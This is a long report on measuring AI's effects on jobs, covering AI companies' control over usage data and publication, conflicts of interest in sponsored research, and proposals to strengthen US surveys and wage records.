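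The main difference is the right to publish. OpenAI promises independence in study design and analysis but wants to coordinate publication to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" could mean adding a footnote about the limits of the data, or a long argument over how to present an unwelcome result. Researchers also have to share intermediate findings with OpenAI. Under the call, a project's only written output could be an internal memo, so a project could meet the stated requirements without the public learning anything from it.

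The terms in the call are preliminary, and the contracts researchers signed may be better or worse. The quality of the published work will be a fairer test, especially if some of it is unflattering. If only favourable or neutral papers appear, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the effects were benign or the unfavourable papers were held up in review.

OpenAI's programme has an advantage for studying effects because it allows projects that follow outcomes for up to a year, and researchers who bring other data might be able to combine them with data on ChatGPT use. For example, a researcher who knew the month each town got fast internet and had monthly counts of ChatGPT use by town could test whether use rose after the connection arrived and whether hiring changed afterwards. They could not test this with three sets of clusters from a few weeks of Claude use.

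### Privacy against verification

Both companies refuse to let outsiders read conversations, and they have a strong case. People paste contracts, medical results and messages from their relatives into chatbots. Removing names is not enough, because a description of an unusual illness in a small town may be enough to identify someone. But the refusal leaves outsiders with no direct way to check the labels, as with OpenAI's figures on distress.

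Anthropic paid more attention to privacy in its pilot. It asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify a user from the clusters it planned to release, and gave them two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more available. The team could not identify a user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated phrases specific to that project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the software, but it plans to make descriptions less specific and substantially raise the minimum number of people in a cluster.

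This test was useful, although Anthropic wrote the definition of a privacy breach that the team used. The test covered only the released results, not how Anthropic stores or uses the conversations. No outside team checked the accuracy of Claude's labels by comparing them with a sample of the underlying conversations.

Better privacy protection can also hide rare events, which are often the ones a monitoring system most needs to catch. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 involves one kind of fraud. A sample of 250,000 will contain about five. If the minimum for a cluster is 20 conversations, the fraud will disappear from the results or end up in a broader category. A researcher would need a sample of about a million (20 × 50,000) to see it, and raising the minimum to 100 would increase that to five million.

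Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each study, which makes it harder to piece together one person's history. But this also means researchers cannot see whether people who hand over most of their work to AI in January are less able to do it themselves in December. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy rules if it supported research that followed people over time.

Outsiders can sometimes find errors without reading private material. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to researchers left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published. But this kind of check works only if a company publishes two sets of figures that should agree, and it is more likely to expose missing data than to expose a classifier that makes the same mistake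 every time.

By contrast, anyone can read the chats in a public dataset such as WildChat, correct the labels and repeat someone else's analysis. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, built WildChat by giving people free access to ChatGPT's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. Because the chats are public, WildChat is good for testing whether a classifier confuses legal advice with fiction about lawyers, or whether two classifiers agree.

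WildChat can't show what share of AI use is for work, because the people who agreed to let others read their conversations are not typical users. Someone who knows that strangers will read a conversation is unlikely to paste in an employer's accounts or describe a suicidal thought. WildChat also contains only chats, and nothing like the long Claude Code sessions that METR studied.

Building a more representative public dataset would require recruiting ordinary users, paying them and protecting what they share, including information about other people who never agreed to take part. Even then, the people with the most sensitive conversations would be the most likely to refuse. For those conversations, the realistic choices are to trust the company's classifier or to let a few vetted outsiders check it under strict confidentiality. The company can refuse such checks unless the law requires them.

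## Do suppliers' interests distort what the public learns?

The companies that decide who may check their data also earn money from the products the data describe. Nobody has produced evidence of invented numbers in the AI companies' regular usage reports. Selective publication is a more likely problem, where a company releases accurate figures on convenient subjects and nothing on the others. Outsiders can't tell whether the company withheld a study or never ran one.

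### Who gains from which answer

AI companies have to please several audiences. Investors want to hear that AI will transform the economy. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out that presenting its technology as revolutionary helps Anthropic attract users and money. Employers want AI to save labour, while voters and regulators worry that it may eliminate jobs. A finding that AI makes workers much more productive but replaces hardly any of them suits all these audiences, so AI companies would have reason to publicise it whether or not it is true.

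Payroll firms and job sites have less at stake in any particular answer about AI. ADP, for example, supplied the payroll records for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of young workers, as the paper discloses, but a fall in junior employment doesn't obviously help or hurt ADP. However, a free monthly estimate is good publicity for a company that sells data or forecasts, and a surprising estimate gets more coverage than a dull one.

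Governments also have a stake in what the data show, as President Trump demonstrated when he fired the head of the BLS over a weak jobs report. Public money can tilt academic research too. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which government-funded research reported a larger boost to the economy from government budgets than other research did, and another in which papers by central bank staff reported larger benefits from central banks' bond purchases.

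### How accurate figures can mislead

A company can first influence the result by choosing the question. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, told the Washington Post that usage data cannot show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. To find out, someone would have to watch the employer redesign its work. She also said AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every job disappears, and pay less attention to worse jobs or to employers who use AI as permission to restructure. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that its researchers use what they learn to improve its products. That is a reasonable aim, but it favours questions about Claude's users over questions about people who lose work to them.

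The choice of measure can change the message even if everyone agrees on the facts. OpenAI's economists reported that AI saves the average user 40 to 60 minutes a day. In an office of ten people who each save 50 minutes, the total is:

10 × 50 = 500 minutes

If ten employees each save 50 minutes a day by using AI, together they save slightly more than one person's eight-hour day. A company could report this as "AI saves each employee 50 minutes" or "AI saves one job in ten", and a company worried about public opinion will prefer the first.

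A company that knows its own results can also choose when to release them, and it can publish long before outsiders have any data to compare. On 23 July 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. According to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), Google released a report the same day which found that AI was helping workers and not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated this in their headlines. The timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, rightly argues that publishing quickly helps policymakers while they can still act, but it also means that they hear the company's account first.

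OpenAI and Anthropic also chose the outside researchers who study their data. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has promised never to work for a large technology company, thinks the prospect of a job can have a similar effect. In his former office at MIT, he told Tiku that most people on that floor had some idea of a future at Anthropic. Researchers who hope to work for a company may avoid research questions hostile to it, even if nobody asks them to.

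### What selective release does to an average

Withholding is the easiest of these methods to put into numbers. Suppose that AI has no effect on pay, and that a company runs many studies of it, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. About half the studies will find a small gain by chance and the other half a small loss. If the company publishes only the gains, the average published result is:

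2 × √(2/π) ≈ +1.6 points

The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard errors. The published average would be wrong even if every published study were honest and competent. Publishing more such studies makes the problem worse, because a reader who averages 100 of them will be very confident of an effect that doesn't exist.

The next table keeps the true effect at zero and changes the rule for what to publish.

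| What the company publishes | Average published result |
|---|---|
| Every study | 0 |
| All the gains and half the losses | +0.5 points |
| Only the gains | +1.6 points |
| The best of five measures from each study | +2.3 points |
| Only gains that are statistically significant at the 95% level | +4.7 points |

The fourth row assumes that the five measures are independent. Measures taken from the same data usually move together, so the real bias would be smaller. Even so, a company that published every study it ran could mislead people more than a company that withheld half of its studies.

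Selective release can even make a loss look like a gain. If AI actually lowered pay by 1 point, about 31% of the studies would still show a gain, and if only those were released, the average published result would be a gain of 1.3 points.

Chance matters less in very large samples. With a standard error of 0.2 points, publishing only the gains would produce a bias of 0.16 points. AI companies have millions of conversations, so they gain little by selecting results that were favorable by chance. They could influence the results much more through their choice of data and measures, which made a large difference to Yin and Ogut's estimates.

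### What happened at OpenAI

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher there, had left in September and later joined METR, one of the groups in Anthropic's pilot. At least one other member of his team had left.

In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives a stronger version, in which the team was already working more or less as that arm. The difference matters because a team can be under pressure to do advocacy without giving in.

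Some of these claims are better sourced than others. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in October 2024, he wrote under his own name that so many people were reviewing OpenAI's output that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics" he cared about. WIRED also saw an internal message from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. But unnamed sources supplied both the content of Cunningham's message and the general claim that OpenAI had become more cautious. According to Gizmodo, which cites WIRED, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. This would give Lehane influence over the research, though it doesn't show how he used it.

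OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. In his message, Kwon said that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but he argued that it was also the leading company putting AI into the world, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Neither statement rules out what the critics described, because a team can publish more and still drop the studies that would embarrass its employer.

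In April 2026 Jasmine Sun made more specific claims in the New York Times. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on that report, lists five projects that Lehane had reportedly killed or sidelined:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- differences in use between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

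All five claims rest on anonymous sources. Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That might be a fair reason to drop long-run forecasts, which are mostly guesswork for such a young technology, but it is a poor reason to drop a study of AI's environmental impact, which is clearly applied research. Sun's sources described a different rule, that OpenAI would not publish research on a problem until it had a solution.

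Some of OpenAI's publications fit that rule. It released its estimates of users in distress together with evidence that its updated model handled such conversations better. But the distress estimates were embarrassing, so OpenAI clearly doesn't hide everything. It also hasn't kept all its data on gender private, since Signals includes estimates of ChatGPT use by men and women.

Saunders treats the five projects as a clear pattern, which is probably right as a description of OpenAI's priorities if the sources are accurate. It doesn't follow that the results were damaging, because nobody outside the company knows what the studies found or how far they had got. The sources' anonymity is a weakness, but it is hard to see what better evidence an outsider could have, because people who still work at a company, or hope to work at another one, have good reasons not to give their names.

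### When companies publish bad news

In October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own workforce. The study used employment records, telemetry, calendars, surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese account, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Junior employees fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of all technical staff to 14%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

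These are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If a technical department of 100 people had tripled too, the number of juniors would have doubled:

Before: 100 × 21% = 21

After: 300 × 14% = 42

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says the company now prefers experienced people, whose intuition is worth more when Claude can run the experiments. He expects the same change to hit the wider economy hard. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, goes too far.

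Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this finding, which was bad news for graduates but not obviously bad for Anthropic. In the same study, Wilmers and colleagues report more code per engineer, more sales per salesperson and more contracts processed, all of which would appeal to an employer thinking of buying Claude. They also report that by August the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour staff worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

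Other details are less flattering. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that waiting for a human caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

A month later Anthropic published 66 interviews with staff and managers at 58 US companies. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Only 1% gave employees more rest. Two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, though only two had eliminated positions and laid people off. Interviews at 58 companies can't establish national rates. The results look bad for workers, but the customers are employers, who may not mind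 learning that they get most of the gains.

A better test of candour is whether a company publishes findings that could reduce its sales, and Anthropic does fairly well on it. Saunders mentions an experiment in which junior engineers using Claude Code didn't finish tasks much faster than others and understood the work less well. Anthropic also published research on people who let Claude make personal decisions and later regretted them. Saunders adds that a reputation for publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand, and that an internal survey of its employees became public only through a leak.

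#### Do warnings sell AI?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering as part of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules that would favour it over competitors. An AI company that warns of mass unemployment is also telling investors that its product can do most of what people are paid for.

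But Anthropic's own economists have not supported the alarming version. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory launched an early-warning measure of job disruption and reported "limited evidence" that AI had affected joblessness so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). In July McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, describes this as a sharp contrast with Amodei's warnings, although McCrory agreed that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

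Anthropic probably wouldn't have allowed McCrory's essay if it tightly controlled its economists' message to frighten people. But having both Amodei's forecast and McCrory's suits the company well, because investors hear that the technology is powerful enough to transform work, while regulators hear that it hasn't done much damage yet. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since Amodei's covers up to five years and McCrory's covers one. Amodei may also believe what he says. His motives matter less than whether the unemployment rate, which was 4.2% in June 2026, comes close to 10% by 2030.

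### Hiring the economists

Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three prominent professors who study AI and the economy, Tiku reported in the Washington Post. Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. All three are on leave from their universities, as Chatterji is from Duke.

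The companies offer better pay, possibly shares, enormous computing power and data that no university has. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who runs a new organisation on AI and workers, is confident that the three will push their employers to release more data. But she worries that the public will lose independent voices if the three can't speak freely, because few people both know the subject well and have the public's trust.

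All three had published research on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI. That doesn't make them uncritical, and their academic records are strong. But a company can influence research through whom it hires, even if it never edits a paper. Hiring can also give it influence over policy. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve named Jones to a task force on AI. Anthropic says he serves as an independent expert, but anyone would find it hard to set aside what they know about their employer's plans, or their financial interest in those plans.

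The most serious allegation in Tiku's report comes from Brad Carson, a former university president, who said that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers in the technology industry had forbidden them to publish. He compared the companies to Exxon, which he said would not let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change. Carson spoke on the record but wouldn't name the companies, so nobody can check his claim. He also has interests of his own, because he chairs a political campaign group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms.

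Having fewer independent experts also leaves fewer people to review the companies' work. An economist who has just left Anthropic, or is about to join it, may be the best qualified to assess its research, but their ties to the company may also make them the least suitable reviewer.

### Uber and other precedents

In its campaign against taxi-style regulation, the ride-hailing company Uber paid economists hundreds of thousands of dollars for research and articles that supported its position. Conlow, writing for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, says this work influenced policymakers who rejected the rules. The economists' university posts helped Uber because lawmakers might have ignored the same arguments from a lobbyist.

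OpenAI advertised its payments to outside researchers in a public call and named the recipients, whereas Uber's money was part of a lobbying campaign. But both companies paid for studies of markets whose regulation affects their profits.

Government-commissioned research isn't necessarily independent. In 2021 the US Department of Agriculture asked university economists to study the beef industry, in which four companies control 85% of processing. Their report largely played down the companies' market power. Conlow writes that several contributors had ties to the industry.

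Medicine has the most evidence on how much sponsorship changes results. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews published from 1998 to 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely to report a statistically significant result that favoured the sponsor. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, but in observational studies the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times as high with industry sponsorship. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so if 10% of independent studies had found such a result, about 71% of sponsored ones would have.

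That is still a huge gap, and nearly all the research on AI usage is observational. Researchers decide how to define a task, whom to compare and which period to use, and each decision could unintentionally favour an employer or sponsor. But drug companies sponsor trials of one product with a clear definition of success, so the medical figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of bias in AI research.

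### How conflicts of interest affect trust

Barrios and colleagues tested how readers react when they learn about such interests. In autumn 2023 they surveyed about 550 leading academic economists, about 1,000 other economists and 1,500 members of the US public. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings in random order and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a randomly assigned possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust.

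One description was about the costs and benefits of a ride-hailing company entering a city. Another was about a digital payments platform, with data from a credit card company. The table shows the average effect of what readers learned about the data.

| What readers learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Ride-hailing: the data were public | +4% |
| Ride-hailing: private data, result unfavourable to the industry | −13% |
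| Ride-hailing: private data, result favourable to the industry | −27% |
| Payments: the company gave up any right to review the paper | +12% |
| Payments: the company kept a right to review the paper | −52% |

The last result was the largest fall in trust in the survey. Across all the economic findings, conflicts of interest reduced trust by about 30%, with falls of 34% among the public and 25% among the leading economists.

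The amount of money mattered little. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and one of $1 million reduced it by 44%. Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. When the author had taken $1 million from a trading company, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among economists who study industrial competition. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, trust fell more among the financial economists.

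The ranking is more reliable than the size of any one effect, which depends on how Barrios and colleagues converted words into numbers. They counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as 50%. Their description of the right of review is also ambiguous, because they sometimes call it a right to block the paper, which is much stronger. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others replied, so people who already worried about conflicts may have been more likely to take part, though the researchers found no sign of this.

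The experiment measured trust rather than accuracy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses data from ADP, which has no obvious stake in whether AI harms young workers. A reader who trusted every study based on private data 20% less would probably trust that paper too little and a company's study of its own product too much.

### Which remedies would help

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and probably the weakest. The American Economic Association requires authors in its journals to disclose payments above $10,000 from an interested party over three years, but readers have to download the statement separately in a zip file, according to Conlow. In a survey by Barrios and colleagues, only 2% of economists thought their profession disclosed conflicts properly. A job that a researcher hopes to get is especially hard to disclose, although in the experiment an author seeking a company board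 seat lost 42% of readers' trust. Disclosures attached to published papers also give readers no information about papers that never appeared.

Preregistration addresses that problem more directly. A researcher publicly records the question, the measure and the planned analysis before seeing the results. If OpenAI had registered the five projects that Sun's sources described, outsiders would now see five entries without results and could ask why. Drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades, until reforms after the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx forced them to disclose more. Saunders notes that compliance is still partial.

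Anthropic's early-warning measure has part of the benefit of preregistration, because Massenkoff and McCrory published it before they saw any large effect. They will find it harder to switch to a more favorable measure if unemployment rises among exposed workers. But preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, and a company that monitors its usage logs every day can check the results before it registers a study. A register also can't show which questions a company chose not to ask.

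Publication rights matter most for outside researchers. In the experiment, learning that a company had waived its review raised trust by 23% among ordinary economists and 19% among leading ones, but the public hardly reacted. A company that wants experts to believe favorable findings therefore has a selfish reason to give up control. It could still check a paper for private information if someone else settled disputes and it had no say over the conclusions. Under OpenAI's published terms, by contrast, the company's review also covers "appropriate context".

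Replication by outsiders can catch errors that the other remedies miss, especially if they use data from a supplier with different interests. Lambert and Schindler did this when they used Revelio's profiles to challenge the payroll evidence on young workers, though the dispute remains open. Outsiders could probably also use Revelio's records to test whether junior hiring at Anthropic fell as much as the company reported, and whether the same thing happened at other AI firms. They couldn't use those records to check the agents' working hours, which only Anthropic can count.

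## How could public surveys and administrative records be strengthened?

The US government already collects much of the data it would need to track AI at work. Employers report the pay of nearly every employee each quarter, and tens of thousands of firms tell the Census Bureau whether they use AI. Most proposals since 2025 would add questions to existing surveys, record workers' occupations alongside their pay, or join survey answers to pay records. No company could cut off access to the resulting data, but some proposals depend on state governments and others would take years to produce results.

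### What the agencies have begun

The BLS released its AI exposure categories in August 2026, alongside its employment projections for 2025–35. It combined existing scores from five outside sources and collected no new data. The top group contains 206 of the 831 occupations, according to TechInformed. That is about a quarter, so the bureau seems to have divided a ranking into four equal groups. If so, the categories can't show overall improvement in AI, because each occupation would stay in the same group even if AI became able to do twice as many tasks in every occupation.

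The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that the categories are only relative, among other limits. Three of the five scores estimate what AI could do based on technology from mid-2023 or earlier. Most of the sources leave out image and video generation, which matters for illustrators. All five treat a job as a set of independent tasks, so they don't reflect how one task can limit another. If AI drafts a contract in seconds but a lawyer still has to check every clause, the checking may limit how much work gets done.

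Customer service and web development are both in the top group, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service to lose 141,800 jobs (5%) by 2035 and web development to grow by nearly 4%. The customer service projection looks cautious, because the bureau's own occupational survey showed a fall nearly as large in the single year to May 2025, although that survey is unreliable for year-to-year comparisons. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that it assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, and departs from this only where it finds convincing evidence. This approach will avoid most false alarms, but will probably make the bureau late to recognise a sudden change.

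States can use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' AI-exposure categories without waiting for the federal government. California is working to combine its own employment data with exposure measures like these, according to the Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*.

The AI Workforce Research Hub is more ambitious, but there is less to assess. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Labor Department is to create it with help from the BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said the public would see it in "the coming months" and hoped it would become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The department's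 web page, *AI workforce hub*, lists 41 founding partners, including OpenAI, Google, LinkedIn and Ramp. Neither Anthropic nor ADP is among them, although the BLS uses Anthropic's data in its exposure categories and the best-known study of AI and young workers uses ADP's.

In August, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling promised to make the Hub companies' findings public. The Hub appears to have released no regular statistics by early December 2026.

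Besides measurement, the Hub offers AI literacy tools and hiring guidance, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. Sonderling has told Axios that he expects AI to assist workers and create new jobs. He may be right, but because the department promotes AI training and has already predicted how AI will affect jobs, it should leave the statistics to the BLS.

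### Better questions

The most detailed proposal for new survey questions is *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. It would add three questions to the CPS every month and a longer set once a year. The first monthly question is whether the person used generative AI for work in the past month, with ChatGPT, Claude and other products as examples. The table shortens some of the other questions.

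| Question | Who would answer | What it adds to a yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you use it? | Users, monthly | Separates daily users from people who tried it once |
| Does your employer provide it? | Users, monthly | Separates company adoption from workers' own initiative |
| How many extra hours would your work take without it? | Users, yearly | A rough estimate of time saved |
| Has it changed the size of your team? | Users, yearly | A possible effect on jobs |
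| What is your main reason for not using it? | Non-users, yearly | Separates an employer's ban from a lack of interest |

Because the CPS already records employment, hours and pay, researchers could compare AI users with other workers directly instead of guessing from exposure scores. They could also track the same workers over time, because households return to the survey after a break. Someone who reported daily AI use one January could report the next January whether they still had a job. The CPS follows addresses, though, so it would lose people who moved away to find work.

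The questions would work even for some groups too small for the CPS to track employment. Suppose that it reaches 150 young programmers and 80% of them use AI. The standard error, ignoring the survey's complex design, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 150) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The survey could therefore estimate that between about 74% and 86% of young programmers use AI, which is precise enough to show that most do.

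Some of the proposed wording needs more work. The highest answer to the question about extra hours is "4 or more", so a worker who saves 4 hours of a 40-hour week (10%) gives the same answer as one who saves 15. The survey could miss most of the growth in time savings as AI improves.

The team question is about "any change in the number of people in your immediate work team". Only employed people who use AI at work would answer it. If AI allowed an employer to cut a team of ten to six, up to six people could report the same cut, and the four who left would get the question only if they had found another job where they used AI. If the employer closed the whole team, perhaps nobody would report it. The answers could show where to investigate, but adding them up wouldn't give the number of jobs lost.

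The foundation also proposes questions about AI for a new group of young people in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same people for decades. Interviews begin in 2027, and the BLS was already designing and testing the questionnaire in 2026. If it leaves AI out of the first round, it can't reliably find out later how these teenagers used AI before their first jobs.

Here too, the proposed wording would cause avoidable problems. Students could answer that AI will have "no effect" on their job prospects, but workers would have to choose between "improve", "worsen" and "don't know". More workers than students might appear worried or hopeful only because they had no neutral option. The youth survey would also cover AI use in the past year, while the monthly CPS question covers the past month, so the two would give different adoption rates even for the same people.

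Adding three short questions would cost little compared with a new survey, but it would lengthen CPS interviews at a time when only about two-thirds of households respond. The White House budget office also has to approve new questions in federal surveys. Delay is probably the greater danger, because data for the missed months can't be recovered later.

### Occupations in wage records

Most states don't require employers to include occupations in their quarterly wage reports, so the totals the Census Bureau publishes from them, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, leave occupations out too. If the reports included occupations, the government could track paralegals or young programmers in almost every county without surveying anyone.

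Goldschlag describes two ways to add occupations to each person's wage record. In one, the Census Bureau would take them from income tax returns, where Americans write what they do for a living. A 2024 project by Bryant and colleagues has already turned many of these handwritten or typed entries into standard codes. This method would require no extra work from employers, but it needs permission to share tax data. A tax return also gives only one occupation a year, so it could miss that a paralegal worked as a waiter from June to October.

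The other way is for states to collect workers' occupations from employers, as Washington state has begun to do. The federal government has little direct authority over these reports. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that Congress could require the information, pay states to update their systems or offer a standard for them to adopt voluntarily. A voluntary standard would be the easiest to pass, but it might produce detailed data for 15 states and none for the rest.

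Employers would also have to translate their job titles into official occupation codes. An "associate" may be a lawyer at one company and a shop assistant at another. The foundation suggests that language models could help, which seems sensible if employers check the results. But if states used different models or instructions, the same job could be coded differently from state to state.

Even a complete set of records would arrive late. Goldschlag puts the publication delay at about nine months, while Beech gives four to six months for the underlying database. A national directory of new hires could help, because employers must report each hire to their state within 20 days and states pass the records on at least twice a month. If AI reduces jobs mainly by discouraging hiring, this directory might show the change months before the wage records do. It would first need to include occupations,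 and statisticians would need permission to use it.

The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Part of the earnings fall came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. These results are worrying, but exposure to AI does not prove that a graduate lost a job to it. The bureau also publishes statistics that link university records to later earnings, but these currently depend on agreements with individual institutions. Goldschlag recommends expanding them.

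### How to join a firm's answer to its wage records

Adding occupations would show which jobs are shrinking, but not whether they are shrinking at firms that use AI. For that, the Census Bureau would have to join its business surveys to the wage records. The procedure might work like this for a law firm that uses AI to review documents:

1. The firm reports in the BTOS that it uses AI. The bureau chose the firm from its own business register, so it already has the firm's federal employer number.
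2. Staff find the same number in state unemployment insurance records and attach the survey answer to the firm's wage reports. If the firm files under several numbers, they have to combine them first.
3. They replace employees' names and Social Security numbers with codes, and count how many people the firm employs, hires and loses each quarter.
4. They do the same for law firms of similar size and location that reported no AI use.

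Suppose that both groups started with an average of 100 employees and that the bureau checked them again after two years.

| | At the start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | 100 | 96 | −4% |
| Similar firms that did not | 100 | 102 | +2% |

The adopters grew by six percentage points less. But if, before they used AI, they had already been falling behind by two points a year, four of the six points might have nothing to do with AI. The bureau would therefore need several years of earlier records, which it has. It would also need to know when each firm started using AI, which a single "yes" doesn't show.

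Choosing similar firms to compare is the hardest part. Goldschlag summarises research, based on the larger Annual Business Survey, that found firms using AI were more productive and paid higher wages than other firms. A simple comparison could overstate AI's benefits if successful firms adopted it first, or understate them if struggling firms adopted it to cut costs.

The length of the study matters too. Another study that Goldschlag summarises followed manufacturers and found that their productivity fell after they adopted AI, then grew. If the Census Bureau had joined the records for only one year, it might have reported only the fall.

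There would be plenty of firms to study. The BTOS sample includes about 1.2 million businesses, of which 10–15% reply. If 21% of those use AI, the bureau would have:

120,000 × 21% ≈ 25,000 firms at the lower response rate

180,000 × 21% ≈ 38,000 firms at the higher one

These numbers would be much smaller for a narrow group such as small law firms in Ohio, but they are large enough for national comparisons in many industries. The work would require no new questions or extra reporting by businesses, so it is probably the best value of all the proposals, provided that the bureau's agreements with states allow this use of their data.

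### What Denmark's records could show

Surveys can be strengthened by linking them to administrative records, as researchers have done in Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers about AI chatbots in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and joined the answers to government records of pay and hours. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and teaching.

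They compared the pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users over time. They also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers whose employers didn't, because keen users may differ from their colleagues in ambition or skill. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and their confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Apollo's American study was far less precise about employment.

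Users reported average time savings of about 3%, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week, which an employer may not notice when setting pay. A reader with only the survey might have expected higher wages or shorter hours, while a reader with only the pay records might have concluded that nobody used the chatbots.

These results don't settle the debate about young workers in the United States. A survey of employed people can't include those who were never hired, and payroll evidence suggests that reduced hiring explains most of the fall in exposed jobs. Chatbots in 2024 were also much less capable than today's agents, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones. The method would still work with newer tools if someone kept repeating the survey.

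An American version would be harder because states collect the pay records and privacy rules differ between agencies. But the Census Bureau could first ask the CPS's AI questions and then try linking the answers to those records. This would help track people who move house, since their pay would still appear in the records if they found another job covered by unemployment insurance.

### Where the recommendations differ

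Four sets of recommendations have shaped this debate: Goldschlag's for the Economic Innovation Group, the Foundation for American Innovation's survey proposals, the economists' letter of September 2025, and a plan for the Research Hub from GovAI, a research organisation. The foundation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2025) summarises the GovAI plan.

All four sources support adding AI questions to the Current Population Survey, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four separate groups, because they are not entirely independent. Goldschlag credits both the GovAI plan and the survey proposals to Sam Manning, a GovAI researcher. Manning also commented on Goldschlag's report and signed the economists' letter.

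The economists' *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) calls for a larger Current Population Survey sample, which last grew in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000 households. Doubling the sample would reduce sampling error by about 29%. That would make the unemployment rate estimate more precise, but it would be an expensive way to study small groups such as young programmers. Adding occupations to wage records would help far more with those groups.

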